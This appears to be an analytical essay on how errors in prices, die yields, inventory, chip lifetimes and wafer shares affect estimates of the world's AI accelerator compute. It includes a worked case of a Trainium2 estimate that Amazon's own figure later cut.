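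Product mix affects the total more when chips differ more in computing power per dollar. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, $1 billion of revenue corresponds to about 64,000 H100e of Blackwells but only 39,000 H100e of Hoppers. The gap between TPU generations can be wider. A billion dollars buys about 226,000 H100e of v6es but only 77,000 of the older v5ps. This gap explains how new assumptions about when the v6e arrived could raise Epoch AI's estimate of TPU computing power by 36%. Confusing the v6e with the v7 would change the estimate little, because they cost about the same per H100e.

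Product mix hardly affects a Huawei forecast that starts from dies, because the two-die 910C has about twice the rating of the single-die 910B. It matters more to an estimate that starts from a count of chips. If 10% of the 800,000 Ascends sold in 2025 were 910Bs that an analyst had counted as 910Cs, their total computing power would be about 6% lower than the analyst's estimate.

A 10% error is more likely in some rows than in others. Epoch AI's price range for the GB200 extends about 12% either side of its midpoint, and an error of that size in all of Nvidia's prices would move the world total by about 8%. Reports of SMIC's die yield range from 20% to 40%, but doubling a wafer-based estimate of Huawei's output would add only about 4% to the world's sales.

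Ratings are usually public, so a 10% mistake in one is easy to avoid. The choice of what to rate matters more. Epoch AI says H100e conversions work best for training, which arithmetic speed usually limits, and that chips with the same H100e value can differ in usefulness because of their memory or software. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The doubling times are nearly nine months and about five and a half months, a larger difference than any plausible error in die yield would make to the world's growth rate.

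### Levels, growth rates and countries

When a quantity grows this fast, an error in its level is equivalent to a short delay:

delay in months = 9 × log₂(1 + error)

A forecast of when the world will reach a given amount of compute will therefore be about 2.4 months too early if it relies on an estimate that is 20% too high. An error of 4%, the effect of doubling Huawei's 2025 output, would shift the date by about two weeks.

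A constant percentage error doesn't affect the growth rate. If Epoch AI's prices were 10% too low in every quarter, it would overstate unit sales by 11% but still find the correct doubling time. If the prices started out right and became 10% too low over a year, it would find growth of about 2.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold, and a doubling time of eight months. Epoch AI's January estimate of the growth rate has a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold, but that interval measures only how well a straight line fits the quarterly estimates and doesn't allow for gradual drift in the assumptions behind them.

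Die yield is especially likely to change over time because it normally improves as a factory gains experience. If SMIC processed 50% more Ascend wafers in a year while its yield rose from 20% to 40%, its output of good dies would triple. An analyst who used the same yield for both years, whether the old or the new one, would report growth of only 50%. This error would barely change the estimate of the world's growth rate.

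The comparison between China and the United States is much more sensitive to Huawei's output than the world total is. Doubling Huawei's output nearly doubles the computing power that Chinese companies produce, because Cambricon is so small. It has a smaller effect on how much compute China has, because China also has imported chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

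If those shares also held at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100e and the United States about 14.4 million, a ratio of 7 to 1. Huawei sold about 710,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025. Doubling that figure would raise China's stock by a third and reduce the ratio to about 5 to 1. SMIC's yield therefore matters in debates about export controls, even though it has little effect on estimates of the world's total.

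### From finished dies to compute in use

A finished die doesn't add to the world's usable compute until someone has packaged, sold and installed it. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is sold ten weeks after its logic wafer is completed and eight weeks after it enters packaging. The plausible ranges are 6 to 10 weeks for packaging and 8 to 16 weeks for memory.

With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, sales rise about 15% in eight weeks and 19% in ten. An analyst who divides this quarter's accelerator sales by this quarter's logic wafers will find too few accelerators per wafer, because some of those wafers are for later, larger sales. If the true die yield is 70%, a ten-week lag will make it look like about 59%.

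Some finished chips may also be unsold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods and $8.8 billion still in production. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of the inventory to data-center GPUs. If 75% of the finished goods were data-center GPUs, those GPUs cost about $6.6 billion to make. At Epoch AI's unit cost, the roughly 700,000 unsold H200s would account for $2.4 billion of that, and the remaining $4.2 billion would correspond to about 650,000 B200s.

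Together those stored chips are equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s, or nearly 12% of the world's cumulative sales. This is an original calculation and is probably somewhat high, because many of the Blackwells were the more expensive B300. Epoch AI includes the stored chips in its wafer and memory estimates but not in its compute stock, so someone who compares the two databases without adjusting for inventory could mistake stored chips for scrapped ones.

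Epoch AI tries to count accelerators that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which estimates how much compute individual companies use, allows for a delay between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips. If that delay averaged three months worldwide, the compute in use at the end of 2025 would be about a fifth smaller than the compute sold, or 16 million H100e instead of 20 million. That difference is bigger than most of the errors in the sensitivity table.

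Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total. It thinks accelerators typically last three to six years. In its data, Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022, but they amount to only 220,000 H100e, about 1% of the stock at the end of 2025. Scrapping every accelerator sold in 2022 and 2023 would reduce the stock by about 8%.

Chip retirement has little effect on the total only while sales are growing fast. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up about 6% of all chips ever sold. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year and stayed there, their share would eventually reach 30%, and the assumed chip lifetime would affect the total more than any yield assumption.

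### The Trainium2 estimate that was 80% too high

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 accelerators. In a note in the data, Epoch AI wrote that it was "relatively confident" that shipments in 2024 and 2025 had exceeded 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

The original figure came mainly from evidence about data centers. Amazon uses the chips in its own data centers and doesn't report sales of them, so Epoch AI started from two sites that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. From satellite data and Amazon's statements, it estimated that they held about 1 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. It then scaled up:

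Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s

Epoch AI puts the first share at 70% to 85% and the second, which it calls a rough guess, at 60% to 90%. Its current version of the calculation gives 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure falls just inside that interval. If Epoch AI's count of the chips at the two sites is right, those sites held about 74% of all Trainium2s, near the top of the 42% to 77% range implied by its assumed shares. The satellite count may have been accurate, and most of the error may have come from the guess about chips that weren't visible from above.

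A forecast based on packaging capacity did better. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used CoWoS allocations to predict 1.1 million Trainium2s for that year. Adding 2024 production, which SemiAnalysis put at about a quarter of 2025's, brings the two-year total to roughly 1.4 million. The forecast started from something closer to a complete count, but one success doesn't prove the method, especially since chips leave packaging well before they reach a data center.

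Each Trainium2 is about 0.67 H100e, so the correction removed about 740,000 H100e from the estimate. That is more than Huawei sold in 2025, but it lowered the estimated world stock by less than 4%, or about two weeks of growth. Even a large error about one of the smaller designers has little effect on the total, whereas an error of the same proportion for Nvidia would change it much more. Nvidia's disclosures make such an error unlikely.

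Those disclosures also correct mistakes in the model. Epoch AI found a bug that had made its Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Fixing it pushed the estimated number of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's published total, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the count returned almost to its earlier level. Nvidia's total constrained the estimate more than the price reports did. No comparable figure exists for Google or Huawei.

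### Scaling up from Nvidia's share of wafers

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many digital minds, meaning conscious computer programs, the world's chips could run. The researcher has a good figure for Nvidia's sales but none for the other designers. An obvious shortcut is to scale up:

world compute = Nvidia's compute ÷ Nvidia's share of wafers

The table applies the shortcut to the 5.97 million H100e that Nvidia sold from January to September 2025, using three published estimates of its wafer share for that year. Adding up the figures for each designer gives 9.2 million H100e.

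| Wafers counted | Nvidia's share | Implied world total |
|---|---|---|
| AI-processor wafers (Morgan Stanley) | 77% | 7.8 million H100e |
| All CoWoS wafers (Epoch AI) | 59% | 10.1 million H100e |
| All advanced logic wafers (Epoch AI) | 7.4% | 81 million H100e |

The last figure is almost nine times too high because most advanced-logic wafers become phone processors and other chips that are not AI accelerators. The first two are much closer, but partly by luck. Morgan Stanley's 77% is a forecast, probably of packaging wafers. Epoch AI's 59% is a share of everything that goes through CoWoS, including products that Epoch AI's compute total leaves out.

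Even a share of the right wafers is a poor substitute for a share of compute, because computing power per wafer varies widely. Before packaging losses, a CoWoS wafer carries about 35 H100-equivalents (H100e) if it holds B300s and about 27 if it holds H200s. The H20 has the same number of dies and memory stacks as the H200, but a wafer with as many H20s would carry only about 4 H100e. Nvidia's share of CoWoS wafers could therefore stay the same while its share of compute rose or fell.

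Estimates based on logic wafers also depend on die yield. Under the earlier assumptions, a TSMC wafer of Hopper dies produces about 54 H100e, while a SMIC wafer of 910C dies with a 20% yield produces fewer than 5. Treating the two wafers as equal in a worldwide count would put Huawei's computing power at more than ten times its real level, and the overestimate would be largest for the company with the worst yield.

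Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of the world's compute. That share is a much better number to divide Nvidia's compute by, but Epoch calculates it by adding up every designer's chips, which already gives the world total.
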